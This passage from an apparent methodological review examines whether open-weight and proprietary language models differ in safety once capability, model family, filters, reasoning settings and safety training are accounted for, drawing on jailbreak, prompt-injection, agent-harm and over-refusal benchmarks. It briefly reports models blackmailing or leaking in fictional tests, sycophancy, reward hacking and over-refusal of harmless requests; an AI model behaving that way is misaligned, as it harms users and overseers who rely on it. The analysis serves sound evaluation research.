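A second invented example shows what can happen when that is false. Three open-weight models have capabilities of 30, 40 and 50 and trust scores of 40, 50 and 60. Three proprietary models have capabilities of 70, 80 and 90, and all score 75 because the trust test gets no harder. A single curve that rises and then levels off fits all six models, so access may have no effect. But the adjusted gap is −15 with the slope from the open-weight models, +25 with the slope from the proprietary models and +5 with the shared slope that least squares gives.

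A researcher can guard against this by repeating the analysis with only the models inside the overlap and reporting how many there are. If the gap changes a lot, the full estimate depended on assuming a straight line. If there is no overlap, as in this example, using a different equation will not fix the problem.

### Slopes that differ between groups

Trust may also rise faster with capability in one group than in the other. Suppose the open-weight models from the first example keep their scores, but the proprietary ones follow trust = 48 + 0.2 × capability. The proprietary models then lead by 8 points at a capability of 50 and by 4 points at 60. If both lines continue to 80, the proprietary models trail by 4 points. A regression with one shared slope would estimate the gap at 6 points, which is correct only at a capability of 55.

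To allow for this, a researcher can add a capability × proprietary term and report the gap at two or three capability levels inside the overlap. With that term included, *g* alone is the gap at a capability of zero. In this example, that gap would be 28 points, which doesn't apply to any actual model.

The slope can also depend on which models or conditions a researcher compares. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU correlated at −0.47 with attack success. After subtracting each model's and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03. Models and languages with higher average accuracy tended to have fewer successful attacks, but a model that did unusually well in one language was no safer in that language.

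Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between capability and safety among models from the same developer varied in sign. It averaged −0.14 for a test of blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios and +0.26 for jailbreaks. A slope estimated across developers may therefore be a poor predictor of how safety changes when one developer makes a more capable model.

Giving each developer its own constant in the regression would remove differences between developers, but also most of the information about access. Anthropic's models are all proprietary, so there are no open-weight Anthropic models to compare them with. Only developers with both kinds of model, such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, would contribute to the estimate of *g*.

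### Families and small samples

Ordinary regression treats every model as independent, although models from one family tend to be above or below the fitted line together. If a family has *m* models whose errors have a correlation of *r* with each other, they are worth about this many independent models:

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Seventeen models with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as two independent models. This matters especially for the adjusted gap, because models in the same family are usually all open-weight or all proprietary.

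The usual remedy is a mixed-effects regression, which gives each model family its own offset and treats the offsets as random draws from a common distribution. Researchers can also calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole developers instead of single models, and repeat the analysis leaving out one developer at a time. None of these methods works well with three or four families, but leaving out each developer in turn at least shows whether the result depends on one of them.

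Small samples can give misleading correlations even without family effects. Wang and colleagues first saw a trade-off between two safety tests in seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value.

Estimating an adjusted gap takes more models than most benchmarks include. If trust scores typically lie 15 points above or below the fitted line, a study needs about 16 models in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point gap, and about 140 in each group for a 5-point gap. It needs even more if the groups differ in capability or if models from the same family have similar scores.

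### Seventy-two models controlling a medical robot

Nakao and Takemoto (2026) report the largest of these comparisons in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*. They put 72 models in charge of a simulated robot in a hospital room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor. Each model could use 11 skills, such as going to a place, picking something up or deleting data, and had to reply with an action plan or refuse.

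The 270 harmful instructions cover nine categories, with 30 in each. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote six of the categories, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini wrote the three that GPT-4.1 refused to write. One instruction told the robot to ignore a sounding alarm, and another told it to give one patient medication labelled for someone else. GPT-5.4 judged each response against the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The violation rate is the share of responses that broke at least one principle. Nakao and Takemoto checked 45 responses by hand and found the automatic scores consistent with their own judgement.

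The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones, a raw gap of 49 points. The published averages imply means of about 28% and 69%, or a gap of 41 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old proprietary model, was a clear exception at 93.3%.

| Family | Access | Average violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Proprietary | 13.5% |
| Gemini | Proprietary | 28.0% |
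| GPT | Proprietary | 36.9% |
| Qwen | Open-weight | 63.4% |
| Gemma | Open-weight | 64.4% |
| Llama | Open-weight | 80.7% |

Nakao and Takemoto report a p-value below 0.0001 for the difference between the groups, but that calculation treats the 72 models as independent. Treating each family as one observation gives much weaker evidence. If access had nothing to do with safety, the three proprietary families would still take the three lowest places among these six one time in 20. The open-weight sample also includes 14 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models that were further trained on medical material. This training made no significant overall difference to safety, so these models add less independent evidence than their number suggests.

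Google's two model families allow a partial comparison within one developer. Gemma's average violation rate was 36 points higher than Gemini's, but some of the Gemma models in the sample are very small, and Google doesn't disclose Gemini's size.

#### The regression on size and release date

Nakao and Takemoto fitted a mixed-effects regression to 45 open-weight models from four families. They took the logarithm of the parameter count, because sizes ran from 0.6 billion upwards, and put size and release date on a common scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In percentage points, the result was:

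violation rate = 69.2 − 10.5 × size − 13.0 × release date + family offset + error

A model one standard deviation larger had a violation rate 10.5 points lower (95% interval 5.5 to 15.4), and one released a standard deviation later had a rate 13.0 points lower (8.5 to 17.6). The regression's predictions were typically off by about 15 points.

They also fitted a version to all 12,150 individual responses, with an offset for each model as well as each family. An increase of one standard deviation in size cut the odds of a violation by about 46%, and a release date one standard deviation later halved them. The evidence was no stronger than before, because the responses still came from only 45 models. The size estimate was 4.1 times its standard error, compared with 4.2 times in the first version.

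In both versions, the estimated variance of the family offsets was zero. Nakao and Takemoto suggest that size and release date largely explain the differences between open-weight families, but with only four families they call this suggestive rather than conclusive. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) had a similar limit, because its more complex mixed-effects models included more kinds of family variation than three families could support. An estimate of zero may just mean that there were too few families to measure any variation.

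Release date may also be a proxy for model family. The Llama models in the sample are from the Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2 series, all released in 2024, and all had violation rates above 60%. If Meta's safety training didn't suit this task, the regression could attribute part of that effect to release date. The trend over time was weaker or less regular among the Qwen models.

#### Whether the access gap was adjusted

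Nakao and Takemoto never adjusted the gap between proprietary and open-weight models for size or capability. In their introduction, they list access among the effects they separate by mixed-effects regression, but their regressions have no term for access and include no proprietary models. They couldn't have adjusted for size, because developers don't disclose it for proprietary models. A capability score would have avoided that problem.

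Violation rates were lower for models released later, both among proprietary models (rank correlation −0.40) and among open-weight ones (−0.46). The two trend lines were roughly parallel, with the proprietary line lower throughout, so release date alone doesn't seem to account for the gap. The paper gives no figure for the distance between the lines.

The coefficients give a rough estimate of how much of the gap size and date could together explain. If the proprietary models were one standard deviation larger and one standard deviation newer than the open-weight ones, the regression would predict a violation rate 23.5 points lower, a little over half of the 41-point gap. To explain the whole gap, they would have to be about 1.7 standard deviations larger and newer. That is conceivable for size, since the open-weight sample includes so many small models, but less so for date. The calculation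 also assumes that the relation among open-weight models holds for proprietary ones and continues beyond the sizes in the sample.

#### The check for over-refusal

A model could get a low violation rate by refusing everything. To check for this, Nakao and Takemoto used GPT-5.4 to rewrite each harmful instruction as a harmless one of similar length and structure, then counted how often models refused the harmless versions.

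The models refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average, and 44 of the 72 refused less than 10%. Across all the models, this over-refusal rate had almost no correlation with the violation rate (−0.10). But within the Claude and Gemini families, with seven models each, the correlations were −0.89 and −0.82, so the versions that broke fewer principles tended to refuse more harmless instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 46.3%.

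Nakao and Takemoto don't compare over-refusal between the two access groups, but the average rate they report limits how much of the 41-point gap over-refusal could explain. If proprietary models had made every refusal of a harmless instruction, they would have refused 33% of harmless instructions on average. Refusing a third of all instructions at random would lower a 69% violation rate by only 23 points. The true contribution of over-refusal must be smaller, since the open-weight Llama-3.2-3B had the highest over-refusal rate, at 57.0%.

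Reasoning settings also differed between the models. Nakao and Takemoto switched extended reasoning off wherever they could, but this isn't possible with Gemini Pro models. GPT models also wrote the instructions, rewrote them and judged the answers, so a bias towards one developer's style could affect the scores.

### Other attempts to separate access from capability

No published study appears to have estimated the effect of access (open-weight or proprietary) on a trustworthiness score in a regression that also includes general capability. Of the several that come close, Jiang and colleagues and *BrokenMath* both report that open-weight models are more sycophantic and that more capable models are less so, but they present these as separate findings.

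bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, used a size cutoff instead. They gave 52 models dilemmas about unavoidable car accidents and measured how far each model's preferences were from those of human participants. Proprietary models came relatively close to the human answers, and so did open-weight models with more than 10 billion parameters. This suggests that small models produced much of the raw gap. But a cutoff is a crude control, and agreement with human preferences isn't the same as trustworthiness, since the participants favoured physically fit people over unfit ones.

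The correlation between capability and safety also gives a hint of how much adjusting for capability could change the gap. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' LMArena ratings and their safety scores. If the slope within each group were equally weak, the adjustment would barely change the gap. But the slope within each group can differ from the overall slope, because the overall correlation also reflects differences between the groups.

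*SciHazard* (2026) reports a raw gap in the harm of scientific answers, with open-weight models averaging 1.41 on its scale and proprietary models 0.94. Most of the gap comes from refusals, since proprietary models refused 58.2% of the time and open-weight models 44.0%. A separate measure of harm per response was similar in the two groups, at 2.63 and 2.49. The breakdown doesn't show whether capability explains the difference in refusals.

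#### Two rough regressions

Wang and colleagues compared developers rather than types of access, and still found sizeable differences in safety after adjusting for capability. They also published scores for 18 models on two tests that suit a regression on access. InjecAgent measures resistance to prompt injection, and AgentHarm measures how little of a harmful task an agent completes. Ten models are proprietary and eight are open-weight, counting Mistral Large, whose weights Mistral has released for research. The table uses developers' self-reported GPQA scores to control for capability. All figures are in percentage points, and a positive gap favours proprietary models.

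| | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | 25.6 | 9.0 |
| Adjusted gap | 21.9 | 7.7 |
| 95% interval for the adjusted gap | 0 to 44 | −16 to 32 |
| Adjusted gap without the three Llama models | 6.9 | 15.9 |
| Adjusted gap without the three Mistral models | 27.4 | −3.7 |

Capability explains little of either gap. Even if the GPQA scores had a reliability of only 0.7 within groups, correcting for this would still leave an InjecAgent gap of 20 points. Model family matters far more. Leaving out the Llama models cuts the InjecAgent gap by two-thirds and doubles the AgentHarm gap, while leaving out the Mistral models reverses the AgentHarm gap. The intervals were calculated as if the models were independent, so they are too narrow. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which can favour weaker models.

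Capability seems to explain more of the gap that Petrova and Burden (2026) report in *Pressure Reveals Character*. They put 24 models through 904 conversations designed to test honesty, safety and similar behaviour under pressure, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 5. They report a proprietary lead of 0.65 points. Their published scores give that figure if OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b counts as proprietary and the proprietary Mistral Medium 3.1 counts as open-weight. Classifying both models correctly reduces the lead to 0.54, and leaving out the three Claude models as well reduces it to 0.35.

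Nine of these models, five of them proprietary, have an ECI score in the sections above. Among the nine, the raw gap in trust is 0.52 points, and the proprietary models are about 11 ECI points more capable. The fitted slope is 0.027 points of trust per ECI point, so capability explains 0.29 of the gap and 0.23 remains. With only nine models, the 95% interval for the remaining gap runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. The slopes within the two groups are almost the same, so the result doesn't depend much on which group's slope is used.

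Averages like these can miss rare but serious failures. In a clinical test, *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* found that the open-weight DeepSeek R1 scored less than a point higher on average than GPT-5.1, a difference too small to matter clinically. But catastrophic failures occurred in 1.5% of cases in the safest tier (DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 Pro) and 6.0% in a four-model tier that included GPT-5.1. The prompts were in Chinese, which may have favoured DeepSeek. Researchers concerned with such failures should run the regression on their frequency as well as on the average score.

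## Separating safety training and product filters from access to weights

Publishing a model's weights doesn't by itself change the model's scores. A downloaded copy run with the same instructions, settings and filters will give the same kind of answers that customers got before the release. If equally capable open-weight and proprietary models differ in trustworthiness, the cause must be some other difference in how developers train and run them. Safety training, filters, system prompts, reasoning settings and over-refusal could each produce such a gap.

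Plans to publish a model can still influence those choices. A developer may do less safety training because it expects users to add their own protections, or more because it can't withdraw the model later. Benchmarks don't show what the developer would have done if it had planned to keep the weights private. They also usually don't account for users' ability to remove a model's safety training by training it further, which is a direct consequence of release.

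### Filters around the model

A filter is a separate program that checks a user's request or a model's answer and blocks it if it looks harmful. Downloaded weights come without one unless the user adds it, while a proprietary product may have several. Suppose a filter stops half of the harmful answers that a model would otherwise give:

| | Harmful requests blocked without the filter | Harmful requests blocked with the filter |
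|---|---|---|
| Proprietary model | 84% | 92% |
| Open-weight model | 78% | 89% |

The gap is 14 points when the proprietary model is tested with its filter and the open-weight model without one. It falls to 6 points when neither model has the filter and to 3 when both do.

A researcher can isolate the effect of filters by running the open-weight model with and without a published filter. This shows how much of the 14-point gap disappears when the open-weight model has a filter too, though the result depends on whether the two filters are equally strict. Outsiders usually can't switch off a proprietary product's filter, so they can't observe the 6-point gap directly.

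The industry consortium MLCommons graded models from late 2024 in its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. Mistral Large and the smaller Ministral 8B earned "Fair" on their own and "Good" with a filter on their answers. A Fair model gives between 1.5 and 3 times as many harmful answers as a reference system, and a Good one between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many. Because each grade covers a range, the results show that both models improved but not by how much. The open-weight Gemma 2 9B and Phi 3.5 MoE earned "Very Good" with no added moderation listed, the same grade as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one above GPT-4o, so filters don't explain every good result.

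MLCommons also publishes results that list "bare models" separately from "AI systems", which may include filters. Comparisons that mix the two are still common. The safety report in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives results for R1 with and without the external risk controls of DeepSeek's own service, but its results for other developers' models include whatever protections surround them. Only R1's results with risk controls are comparable with those figures, while its results without the controls better describe the model that people download.

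### System prompts and reasoning settings

A system prompt is the instructions that a company places before the user's first message. It can change safety scores considerably, as the warning about injected instructions did in INFUSE. A researcher can test its effect by running every model with no system prompt and then with the same safety instructions. If the gap between open-weight and proprietary models shrinks when both have the same instructions, differences in system prompts probably caused part of it. This test doesn't account for hidden instructions that a proprietary service adds.

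Reasoning settings need a similar test, which runs the same model with reasoning on and off. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) did this with xAI's proprietary Grok 4.1 Fast. Both work at Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products. Turning reasoning on reduced the success rate of multi-turn attacks, where the attacker can adapt over a conversation, from 88.3% to 43.5%, and that of single-prompt attacks from 34.2% to 24.0%. A researcher's choice of setting could therefore make this model look much safer or much more vulnerable than an open-weight rival.

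Reasoning doesn't always make models safer, however. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) rates the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as riskier than DeepSeek-V3. R1 and V3 also had different training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning as well as the test on Grok. Researchers should match the reasoning setting across models where they can and otherwise report results for both settings.

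### The ranking in MultiTrust-X

Safety training is harder to isolate because outsiders can't retrain a proprietary model. But they can retrain an open-weight model and see whether its trustworthiness changes enough to account for the gap between open-weight and proprietary models. In *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this gap and then retrained a model.

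Their benchmark, MultiTrust-X, has 32 tasks for models that accept images as well as text. It covers truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness and privacy, with two scores for each dimension. The overall score is the average of those ten, on a scale from 0 to 100.

The researchers tested 7 proprietary and 23 open-weight models. The published scores average 69.9 for the proprietary models and 53.6 for the open-weight ones, a raw gap of 16 points. The four proprietary models from OpenAI and Anthropic average 76.1, while the other three, Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Plus, Tencent's Hunyuan-V and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, average 61.6. Leaving out OpenAI and Anthropic halves the gap to 8 points.

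Microsoft's open-weight Phi-3.5-Vision scored 66.29, above Qwen-VL-Plus (63.51), Hunyuan-V (61.64) and Gemini 1.0 Pro (59.60). Four other open-weight models beat both Hunyuan-V and Gemini. Zhang, Huang and colleagues attribute Phi's result to Microsoft's extensive safety training before release, which they say most of the other open-weight models lacked.

General capability correlated at 0.69 with overall trustworthiness across the 30 models, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.84 by Fisher's formula. Capability therefore accounts for about half of the variance in the scores, but this figure does not isolate its effect, because some truthfulness tasks, such as recognising objects in a picture, also test capability. The correlation may also reflect other differences between the open-weight and proprietary models.

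### Retraining one open-weight model

Zhang, Huang and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open-weight model that ranked 26th of the 30. They used 2,000 examples from VLGuard, which pairs risky requests about images with answers that are mostly refusals. GPT-4o wrote reasoning to go before each answer, so that LLaVA would learn to consider the risks before replying.

They then replaced the model's image encoder, which turns a picture into input for the language model, with one that had learned to withstand images that attackers have subtly altered. The training and the new encoder together raised the overall score from 48.45 to 69.66, nearly the average of the seven proprietary models, while the model stayed about the same size. Training alone raised the score to about 65, so it accounts for most of the improvement.

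In another version, the researchers kept the original encoder and added 10,000 general examples to preserve the model's usefulness. The table compares both versions with the original.

| Score | Original LLaVA-1.5-7B | Safety examples and robust encoder | Safety and general examples, original encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness: seeing and reasoning correctly | 54.1 | 41.7 | 54.5 |
| Truthfulness: resisting misleading input | 48.4 | 32.6 | 40.2 |
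| Robustness: unfamiliar kinds of input | 74.1 | 59.8 | 65.4 |
| Robustness: deliberate attacks | 28.5 | 76.0 | 36.1 |
| Safety: toxic content | 58.0 | 77.9 | 82.2 |
| Safety: jailbreaks | 37.4 | 99.0 | 98.7 |
| Fairness: stereotypes | 70.6 | 87.2 | 80.2 |
| Fairness: bias and preferences | 38.5 | 79.3 | 67.2 |
| Privacy: recognising private information | 48.3 | 50.6 | 48.0 |
| Privacy: not leaking it | 26.8 | 92.4 | 90.5 |
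| Average | 48.45 | 69.66 | 66.29 |

The version with the highest average score lost general utility, which the researchers judge by performance on truthfulness tasks. Its two truthfulness scores fell by 12 and 16 points, and its robustness to unfamiliar input fell by 14. Its ability to recognise private information barely changed. Four scores (deliberate attacks, jailbreaks, bias and leaks) account for the whole net improvement.

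The version with general examples is more useful for separating safety training from capability, because its score for seeing and reasoning correctly stayed at about 54 while its average rose by 18 points, more than the raw gap between proprietary and open-weight models. Safety training can therefore produce a gap of that size without any change in access or much change in basic ability. The experiment doesn't show that safety training produced the proprietary models' lead, because nobody tested those models without it. Capability was also not perfectly constant, since the model became easier to mislead.

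The format of the training examples also mattered. Among versions trained only on safety examples, the one that learned from written reasoning scored about 4 points higher than the one that learned from direct answers on each of two tests of basic understanding. Both refused nearly all jailbreaks.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues also tried two safeguards that act while the model runs, without changing its weights. The stronger one, ETA, raised LLaVA's refusal rate for text jailbreaks from 6% to 69%, but raised the model's overall score only to 55.5. For this model, training made more difference than these safeguards did, though a commercial filter might do better or worse.

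### Over-refusal

Most of the safety, fairness and privacy tasks in MultiTrust-X reward refusals, so a model can gain points by refusing more often. Zhang, Huang and colleagues noticed that a model trained on the original VLGuard examples often began its replies with an apology, even when the task was just to identify risks in a picture.

The comparison model was trained on 2,000 examples from SPA-VL, a dataset with fewer outright refusals. Both models started from LLaVA-1.5-7B and were also trained on 5,000 general examples.

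| Task | Trained with VLGuard | Trained with SPA-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that use images and text | 99.6 | 57.5 |
| Declining to state a preference | 100.0 | 4.2 |
| Identifying risks in a picture | 67.3 | 76.8 |

The VLGuard model is 42 points ahead on jailbreaks but 10 points behind at identifying risks. Neither access nor model size can explain these differences, because both models started from the same weights.

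TrustLLM found that Llama2-7b refused nearly all of its jailbreak prompts, but also refused 57% of a set of harmless prompts. The model's safety scores therefore reflect a general tendency to refuse as well as an ability to recognise harm.

A test for over-refusal needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, like those in Nakao and Takemoto's robot study. Suppose a proprietary model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones, while an open-weight model refuses 75% and 5%. The proprietary model's refusal rate on harmful requests is 15 points higher, but it distinguishes the two kinds of request less well, since the gap between its refusal rates is 60 points, compared with 70 for the open-weight model.

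The researcher can then make the open-weight model stricter, for example through its system prompt, until it also refuses 30% of the harmless requests. If it now refuses at least 90% of the harmful ones, the original gap came from strictness. If it still refuses fewer than 90%, the proprietary model is better at recognising harm, and safety training or capability is a more likely explanation.

### What MLA-Trust held constant

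Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *MLA-Trust*, attributing the proprietary models' lead to safety training and well-designed safeguards, and not merely to size or architecture. They tested 13 multimodal models as agents that operate websites and phone apps, and the five proprietary models took the top five places overall.

The study doesn't separate the effects of safety training and product filters from the effect of access to weights. Every model did the same 34 tasks, with one agent framework for websites and another for phones, which removes differences in tasks and software. But the researchers didn't match the models on general capability, or on size, which the proprietary developers don't disclose. They also didn't retrain any model or switch off its safeguards.

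Elsewhere the paper reports that larger models are generally more trustworthy and gives Pixtral-12B as one example, though it ranked 11th of the 13 models. The claim that size isn't the whole explanation may still be right, but the ranking alone can't support it.

The published scores allow a rough check. Seven of the truthfulness tasks measure how well an agent does ordinary jobs, such as finding information or keeping notes, so their average can serve as a capability score. The proprietary models average 41% on these tasks, and the open-weight models average 31%. On five safety tasks for which Yang and colleagues list refusal rates, the proprietary models refuse 55% of the time and the open-weight models 35%, a gap of 20 points before adjusting for capability.

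The open-weight LLaVA-OneVision falls between two proprietary models on capability:

| Model | Ordinary tasks done correctly | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37.3% | 53.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision (open-weight) | 38.3% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 39.0% | 52.8% |

A gap of about 13 points remains between LLaVA-OneVision and either Gemini model. A regression on all 13 models gives an adjusted gap of 17 points, with a 95% interval of 10 to 24. The interval is too narrow because it does not account for model families, and LLaVA-OneVision is the only open-weight model in the overlap. Still, capability seems to explain only a small part of the refusal gap.

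That leaves safety training, filters and over-refusal as possible causes, and MLA-Trust doesn't distinguish between them. Retraining LLaVA-OneVision with published safety data would show whether safety training could close the gap, and running it with a published filter would show whether filtering could.

The way an agent works also affects how often it refuses. GPT-4o refused 90.5% of harmful requests when it only had to answer, but 70.2% when it had to carry them out step by step. A comparison between one company's chatbot and another's agent could therefore show a 20-point gap even if both used GPT-4o.

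### Differences between developers

Open-weight models from different developers scored quite differently in Cisco's tests, which suggests that access is not the main cause of the gap. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) attacked eight open-weight models, each from a different developer. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts and also ran multi-turn attacks.

| Model | Single-prompt attacks that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded |
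|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |

Success rates for multi-turn attacks differ by up to 67 points across the eight models, although all are open-weight. Chang and colleagues think developers' priorities explain much of this. Meta, for example, tells companies that build on Llama to tailor safety to their own use, and Mistral acknowledges in its documentation that its model has no moderation mechanisms. Google and OpenAI describe more safety work.

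This explanation is plausible, but Chang and colleagues inferred it from the developers' documents and did not test it. With one model per developer, they also can't separate the developer's effect from that of the model's size or capability. Gemma-3-1B resisted multi-turn attacks best but did slightly worse than average on single prompts, a pattern that is hard to attribute to stronger safety training. With only a billion parameters, it may have failed to follow long conversations or produce useful harmful answers. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* gives a similar warning about a DeepSeek multimodal model that looked safe for reasons other than robust safety training.

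Proprietary models from different developers also vary widely in how well they resist attacks. Conley and Chang tested 14 proprietary models, one of them with reasoning both on and off. The success rate of multi-turn attacks was lowest against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, at 7.9%, and highest against Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, at 88.3%. They tested the models without product system prompts or content filters, so these are unlikely to explain the spread.

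Conley and Chang write that "the pattern we documented in open models holds in closed ones", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Multi-turn attacks succeeded more often than single prompts against many proprietary models, including Gemini 3 Pro, where the success rate was 18.1% for single prompts and 73.4% for multi-turn attacks. But all three Nova models were more vulnerable to single prompts.

In a rough comparison using Cisco's results, developers typically differ from their own group's average by about as much as the open-weight and proprietary groups differ from each other. When each developer counts equally, regardless of how many models it has, multi-turn attacks succeed 64% of the time for the eight developers of open-weight models and 39% for the five developers of proprietary ones, a gap of 25 points. The standard deviation among developers is 25 points in the open-weight group and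 29 points in the proprietary group.

The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −11 to 62 points, so the figures are compatible with no difference between the access groups or with a large one. The interval is only approximate, because Google and OpenAI appear in both groups and Cisco used different prompts in the two studies. Neither study matched the groups on capability.

Comparing models from the same developer also doesn't settle whether open-weight or proprietary models are easier to attack. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 26% of the time against Google's open-weight Gemma-3-1B and 73% against its proprietary Gemini 3 Pro. For OpenAI, they succeeded 40% of the time against the open-weight gpt-oss-20b and an average of 18% against four proprietary GPT-5 models. These models differ greatly in capability and age, so neither comparison isolates the effect of access to weights. A researcher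 who tested only one developer's models could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the developer.
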